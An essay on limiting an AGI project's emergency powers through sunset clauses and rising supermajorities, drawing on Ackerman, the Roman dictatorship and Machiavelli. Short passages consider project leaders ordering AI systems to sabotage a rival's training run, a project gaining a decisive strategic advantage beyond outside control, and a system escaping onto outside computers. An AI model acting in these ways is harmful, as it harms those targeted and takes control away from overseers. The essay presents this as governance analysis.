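# Sunset clauses and escalating supermajorities for an AGI project's emergency authority

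## What emergency authority is, and what an AGI project could claim

Emergency authority is power to act outside the ordinary rules during a crisis, and it should end when the crisis does. Its main users are governments. In a war, an epidemic or an uprising, a president or cabinet may rule by decree, restrict movement or detain people without the usual process. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) find that about nine in ten countries have constitutions that provide for emergency powers, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, describes how governments usually set aside some checks and concentrate decisions in the central executive in order to get back to normal.

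An AGI project could face the same temptation. The term here means the company, state programme or international body that leads in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work. A company's ordinary rules come from its board and safety policy, a state programme's from statutes and courts, and an international body's would come from a treaty. Leaders who believe they are losing a race, or who are dealing with an accident, may want to suspend those rules for a while. States' emergency provisions are the closest thing to a tested model of what should happen then, though some have hardly been tested.

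### The parts of an emergency power

According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, every emergency constitution has to settle six questions: what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the measures are legal, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. For an AGI project, it helps to divide these questions slightly differently and pay more attention to how an emergency ends.

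The trigger is the event or condition that permits an emergency. Constitutions list grounds such as war, internal unrest, natural disaster and economic crisis. The average constitution listed about one ground in 1950 and closer to two by 2011. Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020), writing in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* as members of the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law), add that the ordinary powers must be insufficient. This condition matters for an AGI project because, if the project could meet a threat by following its own procedures quickly, it would have no emergency.

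A declaration formally brings emergency authority into force. Alivizatos and colleagues want it to state the grounds and list the powers it activates. In 2017, about 81 per cent of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state make the declaration, and 56 per cent required another body to approve it. Leaders can also act without declaring an emergency. The Venice Commission advises against this, and a time limit that runs from the declaration would never start.

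The holder of emergency authority is the person or body that exercises it, usually the head of the executive. The list of powers defines what the holder may do. A short list is itself a limit, because a project director who may only postpone one kind of test has much less power to abuse than one who may do whatever seems necessary.

Duration is how long the authority lasts before it needs a fresh decision, and renewal is that decision. The renewing body, typically a legislature or a board, is the one whose vote the holder needs to continue. In one survey that Bjørnskov and Voigt use, 35.9 per cent of constitutions by 2017 set a time limit and required legislative approval for any extension, up from just under 19 per cent in 1979.

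The last part is the reversion rule, meaning what the ordinary rules require when emergency authority expires. It may decide the renewal vote. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a law article that models how legislators vote on expiring laws, concludes that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the underlying permanent policy and whether certain key legislators can accept it. Suppose a project's ordinary rules forbid any large training run without an outside audit, and an emergency order has lifted the ban. If expiry would force engineers to halt a run halfway through, board members who dislike the order may still vote to keep it. If the ordinary rules allow the run to finish under closer watch, the same members can vote no without halting it. Expiry also cannot undo what the holder did in the meantime. For example, a model built without safety tests still exists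 after the tests are required again.

### Expiry dates and rising majorities

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes an expiry date inside a single statute from a general sunset law, which requires legislators to review and reauthorise agencies or programmes at regular intervals. Both work by making expiry the default if nobody acts. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, and that the difference is large because it is so hard to get anything through a legislature.

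If a board grants a power with no end date, the members who want to end it must get the matter onto the agenda and win a majority vote, and if they fail, the power stays. If the power expires after sixty days unless renewed, the members who want to keep it must do that work instead, and the power ends if the vote is tied or the board never meets. The Mercatus Center describes the same shift of burden for regulatory agencies, which must justify their continued existence under sunset review.

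Gersen traces the case for forced reconsideration to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on American military appropriations in *Federalist 26*. Hamilton argued that the limit would make Congress debate the army afresh and give the opposition a chance to sound the alarm. Gersen is less sure, because legislators may pass a temporary measure more readily than a permanent one and look at it less closely when it returns. In theory, a string of short renewals could therefore keep a bad policy alive better than a permanent law would. An expiry date may do little if renewal is easy.

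One remedy is to forbid renewal after a fixed point. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) objects that ending a state of emergency regardless of real conditions creates a gap between law and reality, which encourages officials to break the law. He prefers to make renewal harder.

A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half. Its effect is easiest to see in the blocking minority, the smallest number of members who can stop a renewal by withholding their votes. If a body has *n* members and renewal needs *q* of their votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1. This holds only if the rule counts all members. If it counts only the votes cast, staying away does not count as a refusal.

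| Share needed to renew | Votes needed, 100 members | Blocking minority | Votes needed, 9 members | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 60 | 41 | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | 70 | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| 80% | 80 | 21 | 8 | 2 |

The right-hand columns matter because many AGI projects answer to a small board. With an 80 per cent threshold, two directors out of nine can end an emergency, which is a lot of power to give two people during a real one. Weighted votes also change who can renew or end an emergency. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two thirds of the vote plus the agreement of two thirds of the founding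 members. If renewing emergency authority counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could do it alone. If it counted as a major one, the United States would need partners to renew but could still block renewal by itself.

Under an escalating supermajority, which Ackerman calls the "supermajoritarian escalator", each renewal needs a larger share of votes than the last. Right after a shock almost everyone votes for emergency measures, so a higher threshold would make little difference. With each later renewal, a smaller minority can end the measures. Ackerman expects that a divided modern society cannot sustain very high levels of agreement for long unless attacks continue. His argument depends on that division, but a board whose members all owe their seats to the chief executive could meet any threshold at every vote.

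Re-declaration, or declaring a new emergency when the old one expires, can undo both the sunset clause and the escalating supermajority. It restarts the clock and, unless the rule provides otherwise, returns the voting threshold to its lowest step.

### Three kinds of power an AGI project could claim

The mildest claim seems to be that a project's leaders may suspend the project's own safeguards because a rival is close. For example, a company's policy might require six weeks of outside safety testing and a board vote before staff may use a new model for AI research. When a competitor announces a comparable model, the chief executive suspends both steps "until we have our lead back". Published company policies already contain exceptions relevant to such a case. The board would be the natural body to decide whether to renew the suspension, but it may be weak. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*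 (2026) warns that a chief executive could outwit the directors and largest shareholders, collude with them or, once the company has AGI, start ignoring them.

A state could also claim emergency authority over a project, either by commanding it directly or by exempting it from law. Forethought thinks that a government would probably intervene in a private project that came close to AGI, because governments have far more hard power than any company, can monitor what a company does and can take control by force or the threat of it. Forethought also suggests that governments could waive environmental restrictions or redirect energy supplies to speed up a project's data centres. In a hypothetical case that combines command and exemption, a government announces that a foreign power is months from AGI, puts a general in charge of a company's laboratory, forbids the researchers to resign and exempts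 the new data centres from environmental review. In the United States, the president might begin by declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. One advantage in this case is that courts and legislators are outside the project, but the government would inspect it poorly because it also wants the project to win.

The most serious claim is that a project may use its own AI systems against outsiders. Forethought lists things that the first project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be able to do, including disarming other military powers without bloodshed and stopping rivals from building their own through sabotage, persuasion or force. Suppose, on a smaller scale, that a project's leaders order its systems to break into a competitor's data centre and corrupt a training run, on the ground that the competitor is careless and its model would be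 dangerous. Even if they are right, the people targeted have no seat in the body that votes on renewing the emergency authority, so requiring a supermajority of insiders does not protect them. Forethought also expects countries that fear domination by a project to be more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. Claiming this power could therefore help cause the crisis used to justify it.

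### Decisive strategic advantage

All these limits assume that somebody can enforce them. That would fail if the project had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no outside actor could stop it from doing what it wants. Forethought defines the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project could gain such a lead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the work of improving AI. AGI would then lead quickly to superintelligence, and the project would pull ahead before others could react.

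Forethought calls its picture of such a project speculative and describes the note as work in progress. It says the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can go without relying on third parties. Bottlenecks may slow progress, or competitors may soon catch up, in which case no project would get that far ahead. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to escape control, because its own government can step in. It considers a consortium of governments harder for outsiders to check than a single state.

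An expiry date on emergency authority has force only if it falls while the renewing body, a court or a government can still make the holder obey. A project that has reached a decisive strategic advantage might still hand power back when the renewing body votes no, but only by choice. Even a sensible deadline can come too late. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project makes the whole arrangement interim, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, a deadline five years out would arrive long after anyone could enforce it.

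### Why a race makes a poor emergency

Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve states of emergency for exceptional, short-term threats. They exclude dangers that modern societies can never fully remove, such as common crime and sporadic terrorist attacks, though they concede that nobody can draw this line in the abstract. Competition between AI developers seems to be this kind of danger, because it is the industry's normal condition.

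Ackerman made a similar point about the "war on terrorism". A war between states visibly ends with a surrender, an armistice or a treaty. A war on terrorism has no such moment, because one network can break up and morph into others, so emergency powers that rest on it can last forever. A race has no clear end either. One rival falls behind and another catches up, and when the leader matches a competitor's model, work on the next generation has already begun. Even building AGI would not end the race, since the project would then be racing to superintelligence. Political goals can be just as open-ended. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report, describes the task of the Super Intelligence Force that Donald Trump announced in October 2026 as coordinating federal efforts so that America goes on leading the world in superintelligence. That is not a claim to emergency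 authority, but if someone did rest emergency authority on such a goal, no event would ever count as its completion.

A race could end in two ways. The rivals could reach an agreement that each can verify, which would be a clear end, but the holder of emergency authority would have little reason to hurry towards it. Or one project could win outright by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, after which the holder would no longer need anyone's vote.

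Ackerman's own argument partly supports defenders of broad emergency powers. He gives two reasons for such powers. The existential reason is that the state's survival is threatened, and limits may deprive it of the powers it needs. The reassurance reason is that the state will survive but must show a frightened public that it is in control. He designs his limits for terrorism, which he places under reassurance, and allows that unlimited power may be a plausible answer to an existential threat. The leaders of an AGI project would surely call their race existential, since a hostile rival with a decisive strategic advantage could end their country's independence. They might be right. But if they gained that advantage themselves, it would make their emergency powers permanent. Ackerman could say that a government facing terrorism would be strong enough in the short run and too strong in the long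 run. In an AGI race, a government could be too weak to survive in the short run or too strong in the long run, so neither his case for limits nor the old case for unlimited power fully applies.

Members of a legislature can see a flood and read hospital figures in an epidemic, but it is harder for them to judge whether a rival laboratory is three months behind. The answer depends on the project's own test results, its guesses about the rival's progress and perhaps secret intelligence, and the people asking for more time hold most of this material. Ackerman describes the same problem as the executive's "informational monopoly" and thinks a rising threshold makes it worse, because a holder of emergency power who needs more votes has more reason to hide information that might lose those votes.

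Some events within a race are better grounds for declaring an emergency than the race itself. If thieves copy a project's model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system), or one of its systems escapes onto outside computers, the event has a date, outsiders can examine much of the evidence, and investigators can often say when the worst is over. If a declaration names such an event, and not only the race, the body voting on renewal has evidence to check at each vote and doesn't have to rely on the word of whoever holds the emergency powers.

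## Rome: a dictator for six months

From about 501 to 202 BC, when a war or domestic crisis was more than the usual officials could handle, the Roman Republic appointed one man, called a dictator, to deal with it. The word did not yet mean a tyrant. A dictator held more power than anyone else in the state while he carried out his task, and then he stepped down. Writers on emergency powers often cite Rome because dozens of men held this power and, for three hundred years, none of them used it to take over the state. Historians disagree about why, which matters to anyone who hopes to get the same result by writing an expiry date into a charter.

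### How the office worked

In ordinary years the Republic divided power among officials elected for one year. The two consuls at the top commanded the armies, and either could veto the other. The historian Devereaux, in *The Roman Dictatorship*, compares this to an American cabinet whose members are elected separately and don't report to one another. Rome had no written constitution and its rules were mostly customs, so Devereaux infers the rules of the dictatorship from what the Romans did in the eighty-odd recorded cases.

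The process usually began when the Senate, a council of former officials that could advise but not command, advised the consuls to name a dictator. They almost always agreed. Devereaux finds one refusal, in 431 BC, when the tribunes (officials who protected the common people) had to pressure the consuls into it, and the two consuls drew lots to decide who would choose. A consul could name anyone except himself, which Ackerman thinks gave the consuls good reason to resist a dictatorship unless they really needed one. The job usually went to a former consul, though no rule required it. In 249 BC the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, furious that the Senate wanted a dictator because he had bungled a campaign, named his own freed slave, who had to resign.

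Every dictator had a stated task, usually a military campaign but sometimes putting down unrest, holding elections while both consuls were away, or performing a ritual such as hammering a nail into the temple of Jupiter. He outranked the consuls within that task but had little authority beyond it, and some dictators kept strictly to this limit. In 216 BC, after the battle of Cannae had killed a large part of the Senate, the Romans appointed Marcus Fabius Buteo dictator to enrol new senators, and he announced that he had no right to remove existing ones. Manius Valerius, dictator in 494 BC, won his war and then urged the Senate to compromise with the common people, who were in revolt. When the Senate refused, Valerius said that his powers did not extend to the quarrel at home, and resigned.

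According to Ackerman, dictators also had to get their money from the Senate, and they could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. They could propose laws to the voting assemblies but could not make laws alone. The other officials stayed in office throughout the dictatorship.

A dictator served until he finished his task or six months passed, whichever came first. By the usual account, the term could not be renewed. The consuls stayed in office throughout, so they took back full control when the dictator resigned, and Rome did not have to extend a dictatorship to avoid a gap in government.

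### Three dictators and their terms

In 458 BC an enemy force surrounded a Roman army, and the Romans turned to Cincinnatus. According to Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, he was made dictator for six months, rescued the army and resigned on the sixteenth day. He would have resigned sooner, but he stayed for the trial of Marcus Volscius, who had given evidence against his son. Fear of the dictator kept the tribunes from obstructing the trial. Even a dictator as admired as Cincinnatus therefore kept his power a few days longer than the war required, and that power helped settle a family grievance.

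Cincinnatus, or perhaps a relative, served as dictator again in 439 BC, this time against an alleged plot at home. Spurius Maelius, a rich grain dealer, was accused of wanting to make himself king. The dictator resigned after only twenty-one days, but by then his deputy had killed Maelius without a trial.

Quintus Fabius Maximus, dictator in 217 BC, needed all six months and could have used more. Hannibal was in Italy, and Fabius followed him without offering battle, hoping to wear him down. Many Romans hated this strategy, and by a special law they gave his deputy, Minucius, equal power. Fabius then had to rescue Minucius from a battle that went wrong. Fabius's term ended with Hannibal still in Italy. The next year's consuls fought at Cannae, and Devereaux blames the disaster there on the abandonment of Fabius's strategy. A term limit can end a sound policy as easily as an abusive one, and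 Rome's leaders had no vote by which they could have continued this one.

Few dictators had much reason to serve the full six months. That was too short a time to build a following, and a man who solved the crisis quickly and left office with some ceremony gained a reputation he could use for the rest of his career.

### How far to trust the early record

Livy wrote more than four centuries after Cincinnatus's first term, and he knew that his sources were poor. He complains that families had falsified the history with funeral speeches and false inscriptions that claimed great deeds and offices for their ancestors. For example, Aulus Cornelius was certainly dictator one year, but Livy couldn't tell whether he was appointed to fight a war or to give the starting signal for the chariot races because the usual official was ill. Livy also wasn't sure who the first dictator had been.

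Modern historians are more skeptical. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, a website on Roman history, cites the historian Timothy Cornell's view that many of the roughly twenty dictatorships before 367 BC are extremely uncertain. Tradition credits the general Camillus with five of them, but Cornell thinks only one has a serious claim to be historical.

The early dictators may also have had less power than later writers described. In a master's thesis, *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C.*, Easton (2010) argues that they had the same power as a consul and served mainly as extra commanders. The lists record seventeen dictatorships in the twenty-three years of one war against the Samnites, which looks more like routine staffing than a last resort. Easton thinks that writers who had lived through or read about Sulla, the dictator of the 80s BC, projected his absolute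 power back onto the early office. This is one reading among several, but if it is right, the early dictators' restraint is less impressive, because they had less power to give up.

The evidence is better for the third century BC, and Fabius's dictatorship is much more reliably documented than Cincinnatus's. The early stories are useful evidence of what later Romans thought a dictator ought to do, but weak evidence of how often dictators did it.

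### Did any dictator overstay?

Ackerman finds Rome's record encouraging, though he does not want to copy it, since a modern state would be unlikely to replace an experienced leader in mid-crisis. He writes that about ninety dictators held office in three hundred years, and that none broke the six-month rule or used his powers to name another dictator when his term ended. His source is Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist who published a survey of emergency government in 1948.

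Some ancient evidence supports him. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, a speaker argues against a special command for the general Pompey by recalling that earlier Romans never appointed a dictator for longer than six months. But the speech is set in 67 BC, well over a century after the last regular dictator, and Dio wrote it much later still. The strict version of the rule owes much to the nineteenth-century German historian Theodor Mommsen, who set out to describe Roman public law as a closed system and gave the dictatorship an absolute limit of six months.

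In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), the legal historian Marc de Wilde identifies six of ninety-four recorded dictators who seem to have stayed well beyond six months. He found no ancient writer who treats the overrun as a scandal. In one story, the Romans would not let Camillus resign until the end of the year after the Gauls sacked the city in 390 BC, though this is one of the dictatorships that Cornell doubts. Some Roman lists also include four "dictator years" between 333 and 301 BC, in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls. Key to Umbria contrasts these with Livy's account, which has an apparently complete run of consuls, and historians generally think the dictator years were invented.

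Mark Wilson comes to a similar conclusion in *Dictator* (2021), a full history of the office. According to a 2022 review, he accepts that the six-month limit may have bound the first dictators but thinks it fell out of use once they had set the example of resigning when the work was done. He also argues that Sulla would never have risked invalidating everything he did as dictator by overstaying a real limit. That argument seems weaker, because the law that appointed Sulla set no time limit and would have protected him either way.

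The claim that no dictator broke the limit is probably false, but a narrower claim is much better supported. Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC and finds none in which the holder seized the state or led a major violent revolt. De Wilde agrees that nobody turned the office against the constitution before the first century BC. The count makes Rome's record look a little better than it was, since it includes men who only held an election or opened the games and had almost no power to abuse.

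### Trust or task

De Wilde argues that *fides*, roughly good faith or trustworthiness, restrained dictators. Romans treated it as a legal, moral and religious duty, and Fides was a goddess with a temple on the Capitol. An official held his power as a trust, and one who abused it offended the gods and lost his good name. De Wilde concludes that such informal restraints mattered at least as much as formal ones like the six-month term. In *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues more broadly that laws are only one of several ways to constrain power, and that scholars widely cite the Roman example but understand it badly. She names seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, which undermines another supposed formal limit, that a dictator could not change the constitution.

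An explanation that rests on trust is hard to test. Much of the evidence for *fides* comes from the same moralising historians who supply the stories of restraint, and they wanted their readers to admire both. Romans also broke faith. De Wilde mentions Servius Sulpicius Galba, a commander who faced prosecution around 150 BC for betraying tribes in Spain but escaped punishment.

In Wilson's account, as *Dictator* summarises it, the task was the main limit on a dictator, who resigned because the reason for his appointment had gone. Only one of the 66 cases involves a man who tried to stay on beyond his mandate. He was probably Lucius Manlius, whom the Romans appointed in 363 BC to hammer in the ritual nail. Manlius began raising troops for a war instead, and the tribunes forced him out. Everyone could see that the nail was in the wall, so the task worked as a limit here. The limit was flexible,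 though, and dictators sometimes took on a second military job or stayed to hold elections or pass laws, usually because others asked them to.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. A stated task let other Romans tell when a dictator had gone too far, and a shared sense of duty gave both them and him a reason to care. Neither required an exact end date, though the six-month limit may still have served as a backstop for tasks with no obvious end, like Fabius's war against Hannibal.

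### How it ended

The last regular dictator listed by Imperium Romanum, a popular history site, was Gaius Servilius Geminus in 202 BC. Rome then appointed no dictator for about 120 years. Its wars had moved to Spain, Greece, Africa and Asia, and the Senate preferred to send out proconsuls, commanders with a consul's power over one region. Like a dictator, a proconsul had a single assigned task, but several could serve at once and the Senate could keep them in post for years. Wilson thinks the nobles also preferred to act together through the Senate and were reluctant to trust one man with the gravest tasks.

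The danger came from these long commands. Gaius Marius led armies continuously from 107 to 100 BC. Sulla had commanded troops for three years when his enemies took away his next command in 88 BC, and he marched his army on Rome. He returned from a war in the East in 83 BC with soldiers who had followed him for more than five years and might face punishment if he lost. Rome still had customs that limited dictators, but no dictator was in office, and the commanders who threatened the city held power under other titles.

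By 82 BC one consul was dead and the other had fled. The proper remedy was an interrex, who served for five days and could only hold elections. Sulla instead had himself made dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic" by a law that the interrex proposed and the voters passed while Sulla's men were killing his opponents by the thousand. Devereaux regards this as a new office under an old name. Sulla could make laws alone, choose and expel senators, and ignore the tribunes. He had no end date, and his task was so broad that only he could say when he had finished it.

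Sulla resigned in 79 BC according to Devereaux, or in 81 BC according to the list on Imperium Romanum. Wilson takes the resignation as a sign that Sulla was trying to follow the example of the old dictators. Sulla also seems to have thought of his dictatorship as a one-off, but he had shown how to get the office by law and by force, and his laws could not undo that precedent.

Julius Caesar became dictator in 49 BC. A friendly official proposed the law, and Caesar threatened the tribunes who stood in his way. He was then reappointed repeatedly until 44 BC. Devereaux presumes that each term ran for six months, while the usual reconstruction gives him eleven days in 49, a year from 48 and ten years from 46. On either version, renewal never became harder, and no one was left in a position to refuse it. In February 44 BC Caesar became dictator *perpetuo*, which most writers translate as "for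 life". Wilson reads it as "without interruption", meaning for as long as Caesar saw fit. A group of senators killed him a month later.

Mark Antony then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and made it a capital crime to accept the office. The ban was popular but did not prevent one-man rule. When the Romans offered Caesar's heir Augustus the dictatorship in 22 BC, he turned it down because he had found other ways to hold absolute power.

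### Machiavelli's case for short terms

In his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, the Florentine political writer Niccolò Machiavelli disagrees with people who blamed the dictatorship for Caesar's tyranny. He argues in chapter 34 of the first book that if the title had not existed, Caesar would have taken another, because a man with enough force can easily get a title, but a title does not give him force.

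He then explains why the older dictators were safe. They held office for a short, fixed time and only for the purpose of their appointment. They could choose remedies on their own and punish without appeal, but they could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. The Romans of the time were also not corrupt. Machiavelli's argument depends on all of these conditions together, so it gives little support to anyone who wants to rely on the time limit alone.

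He argues that a republic needs such an office because ordinary government is slow. Without a lawful fast procedure, a republic must either keep to its rules and come to ruin or break them to survive. He worries about breaking them even when it works, because once people are used to breaking the rules for good ends, someone will break them for bad ones under the same pretext. This is the best reason for an AGI project to write down an emergency procedure in advance, even if nobody expects to use it.

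Chapter 35 of Machiavelli's work discusses the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans chose in 451 BC to draft a code of laws, with full power for a year. The Romans then elected a second board, whose members stayed on after their term ended and ruled as tyrants until a popular revolt removed them. Like the dictators, the decemvirs had taken office lawfully. Machiavelli first blames the length of their term, since he considers unrestricted power for a year or more always dangerous. He also notes that the consuls, tribunes and Senate all remained under a dictator, while the Romans had suspended the consuls, the tribunes and the right of appeal under the decemvirs. No official was therefore in a position to make the decemvirs leave when their term expired.

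Machiavelli adds that even an uncorrupted people is no protection, because absolute power corrupts them very quickly and wins friends and partisans. This could happen within months in an AGI project if a director with emergency authority also controlled pay, promotions and access to the most capable models.

### What a written rule cannot supply

Rome elected new consuls every year, so a dictator held power among people with their own claims to it. The new consuls would take office whatever he did, and he would soon be an ordinary senator among men he had commanded. The head of an AGI project usually has no fixed term and no successor waiting. A chief executive whose emergency authority expires still runs the project, with the same staff and the same reasons to want that authority back.

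The dictator's rivals also held offices that he had not given them and could not take away. Devereaux thinks they would have stopped cooperating with any dictator who announced that he was staying on, and by the third century BC the tribunes also had the powers to block him. A project's charter can require a board vote, but it can't guarantee that directors will have independent standing and be willing to use it. The project could come closer to this by giving some votes to people its leaders neither appoint nor pay.

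The army is the hardest of these to reproduce. Roman soldiers in this period were citizens who served for a campaign and then went home to their farms. To overthrow the Republic, a dictator would have had to persuade them, within a few months at most, to abolish the assemblies they voted in. Later commanders kept the same men for years, and Sulla and Caesar both took Rome with soldiers who had come to depend on them. An AGI project today still needs the cooperation of engineers who can refuse an order or resign, but it would need them less as its AI systems took over the work. A director could then ignore the deadline with few people left to persuade, unless the developers had built those systems to stop obeying when the term ran out.

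## Ackerman's proposal: each renewal needs more votes

Roman dictators served a fixed term that could not be extended, so Fabius had to leave office while Hannibal was still in Italy. Ackerman wanted to let a government keep its emergency authority in a case like that, but only by winning more votes at each renewal. He was writing in early 2004 and expected more terrorist attacks on the scale of September 11, 2001. The emergency power he mainly had in mind was preventive detention, which would let the police arrest people without the evidence an ordinary arrest needs and hold them for 45 to 60 days before a judge weighed the case against them. His voting rule would work the same way for other powers, including those an AGI project might claim, but not all of his reasons for it carry over as easily.

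### The timetable

Ackerman would let the executive act alone only until the legislature can meet, for at most one week if it is in session and two weeks if it is not. The emergency authority then lapses unless a majority votes for it, and this first approval lasts two or three months. Extending it for two more months takes 60 per cent of the votes, a further two months takes 70 per cent, and every renewal after that takes 80 per cent. The table assumes that the first approval lasts two months.

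| Vote | When it falls | Share needed | Blocs that win this vote but lose the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One or two weeks after the declaration | More than half | Over 50% but under 60% |
| Second | 2 months after the first vote | 60% | 60% but under 70% |
| Third | 4 months after the first vote | 70% | 70% but under 80% |
| Fourth and later | 6 months after the first vote, then every 2 months | 80% | None: 80% or more wins every time |

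Ackerman does not insist on these exact figures. He suggests three-month extensions, a slower rise or a lower final threshold for readers who find the timetable too fast, and he thinks almost any version would be better than the law of 2004. But he does want the threshold to start low. If first approval needed 80 per cent, 21 members out of 100 could stop a government from acting in the week after an attack.

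### How long a loyal bloc can last

Suppose the holder of emergency authority can count on a fixed share *s* of all the votes, and let *q*ₖ be the threshold at the *k*-th vote. The holder wins the first vote if *s* is more than one half, and each later vote if *s* ≥ *q*ₖ. Its authority lasts until it loses a vote. A holder with 55 per cent of the votes keeps its authority for two months after the first vote, one with 65 per cent for four months, and one with 75 per cent for six. A holder with 80 per cent can keep it indefinitely.

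The highest threshold determines whether a bloc can extend an emergency indefinitely, which is why Ackerman criticises South Africa's rule for stopping at 60 per cent, a share that one dominant party could hold by itself. How fast the threshold rises matters only for blocs that have a majority but fall short of the highest threshold. Under Ackerman's proposal, six loyal directors on a board of nine could extend an emergency to the fourth month, seven to the sixth, and eight indefinitely.

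The holder may also be able to add supporters to the board. If emergency authority includes the power to replace directors, a holder who is two votes short of renewal can replace two opponents with friends. Ackerman would bar the use of emergency authority to change the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive, or to restrict political speech and association. An AGI project would need an equivalent ban, because the rising threshold otherwise gives the holder a reason to remake the board.

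As the threshold rises, a governing party needs more votes from its opponents. With 55 of 100 seats, it must win over 5 of the 45 opposition members at the second vote, 15 at the third and 25 at the fourth. By then more than half the opposition has to agree that the emergency is real, and its members can ask for concessions in return.

### Declaring a new emergency

Ackerman proposes in a footnote that when an emergency expires, the threshold for declaring another should start where the old one stood and fall on the same schedule by which it rose. If the old emergency needed 80 per cent, a new one also needs 80 per cent at first, 70 per cent after two months, then 60 per cent, and finally a simple majority.

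If 75 of 100 members vote to continue in the sixth month, they lose, because renewal then takes 80 votes. If the threshold simply reset, the same 75 could declare a new emergency the next morning and continue it for another six months. Under the footnote, they still need 80 votes to declare one, and must wait two months for the threshold to fall to 70.

That is an obstacle, but a limited one, because the 75 can start again after the wait. Ackerman does not say what the threshold would then be. If it restarts at 70 per cent and rises again, they get two months of emergency authority, lose the following vote, wait two more months and declare again. A bloc of 55 could do the same at lower thresholds. So a bloc with more than half the votes, but too few to win the top vote, could have emergency authority about half the time, rather than all the time as a simple reset would allow.

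The gaps between emergencies would matter a great deal to detainees under Ackerman's proposal, because courts would start hearing their petitions as soon as an emergency ended, and prosecutors would have to release anyone they had no evidence against. The gaps might matter much less for an AGI project. If the emergency authority suspends a ban on untested training runs, its holder can schedule the runs for the months when the ban is off.

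The falling threshold also applies to new, unrelated emergencies. If a second attack came a week after the first emergency had expired, the government would need 80 per cent of the vote to respond. Ackerman could argue that almost everyone votes yes after a real attack, which is probably right when everyone can see the damage but less safe to assume when the evidence is a secret assessment of a rival laboratory. The footnote covers only the votes and leaves open whether each new declaration gives the executive another week of acting alone. If it does, a holder of emergency authority could act alone for several weeks in a row under a scheme that allowed declarations on weak grounds.

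### Why the votes should get harder to win

Ackerman argues that a vote every two months marks the emergency as provisional, and that before each one politicians, journalists and citizens have to ask again whether they still need emergency powers. But he doubts that debate is enough. If a bare majority kept voting yes, people would come to regard emergency powers as a normal part of government. A rising threshold sets the emergency on course to end, because everyone can see that 80 per cent support will not last.

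Ackerman also argues that detaining someone without proper evidence does more harm the longer it lasts. He rejects some people's view that a longer stay makes the wrong no worse, since six months in detention wrecks a life in a way that a week does not. If the harm increases, it makes sense to require more agreement before allowing more of it.

A government can also use an emergency at elections, by telling voters that patriots must not change leaders in a crisis. It can't easily pose as the country's sole saviour if the emergency continues only because the opposition votes for it. Ackerman expects the rule to make the emergency milder too, because a president who will need 70 or 80 per cent of the votes for later renewals has reason to keep his officials from abusing their powers now. He thinks minorities who are likely to be suspects would gain some protection through their representatives,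 though he admits that this effect would be weak in the America of 2004.

His most interesting argument concerns legislators who dislike the emergency but are afraid to say so. In the first weeks they can vote for it without betraying their principles, because it would pass whether the vote was 99 to 1 or 75 to 25. Having shown that they are tough on terrorism, they can later say that they have supported the president twice, that the situation is stabilising and that it is time to stop. In Ackerman's example the renewal then fails with 79 votes for and 21 against.

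To suggest that enough legislators would vote against renewal, Ackerman cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, which graded members of the House of Representatives on fifteen issues in the Congress that sat in 2001 and 2002. It counted 115 members on its side on 80 per cent of them, more than the 88 needed to block a renewal in a House of 435 under an 80 per cent threshold. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad expansion of surveillance and police powers, by overwhelming margins. General sympathy for civil liberties did not produce many "no" votes when people were frightened, and it is unclear whether it would have done so six months later.

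Prosecutors and judges would also change their behaviour. Prosecutors who know the emergency will end have to prepare cases against their detainees or face an embarrassing mass release. Judges, whom Ackerman expects to be timid just after an attack, can return to protecting rights once the legislature has publicly taken responsibility for ending the emergency.

If a renewal needs 80 votes and gets only 75, but the president keeps using the emergency powers, the judges have an easy case. They can rule on the vote count without deciding how dangerous the terrorists are.

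### Who gets to see the evidence

Because a rising threshold also tempts the executive to hide mistakes, Ackerman adds rules about information. Opposition parties would hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the chair would come from the opposition. To prevent the choice of an obstructive chair, the opposition would nominate three candidates and the governing side would pick the one it found least objectionable. The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to all documents.

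The committee majority would decide how much to tell everyone else. Ackerman does not want total openness, because terrorists read newspapers, but he notes that much secret information goes stale within a week or so. Before each renewal, the committees would report to the whole legislature, in secret session if necessary, and members could tell the public the main points. After the emergency ended, the legislature would hold an inquest, again with an opposition chair and majority, and publish a report within a year.

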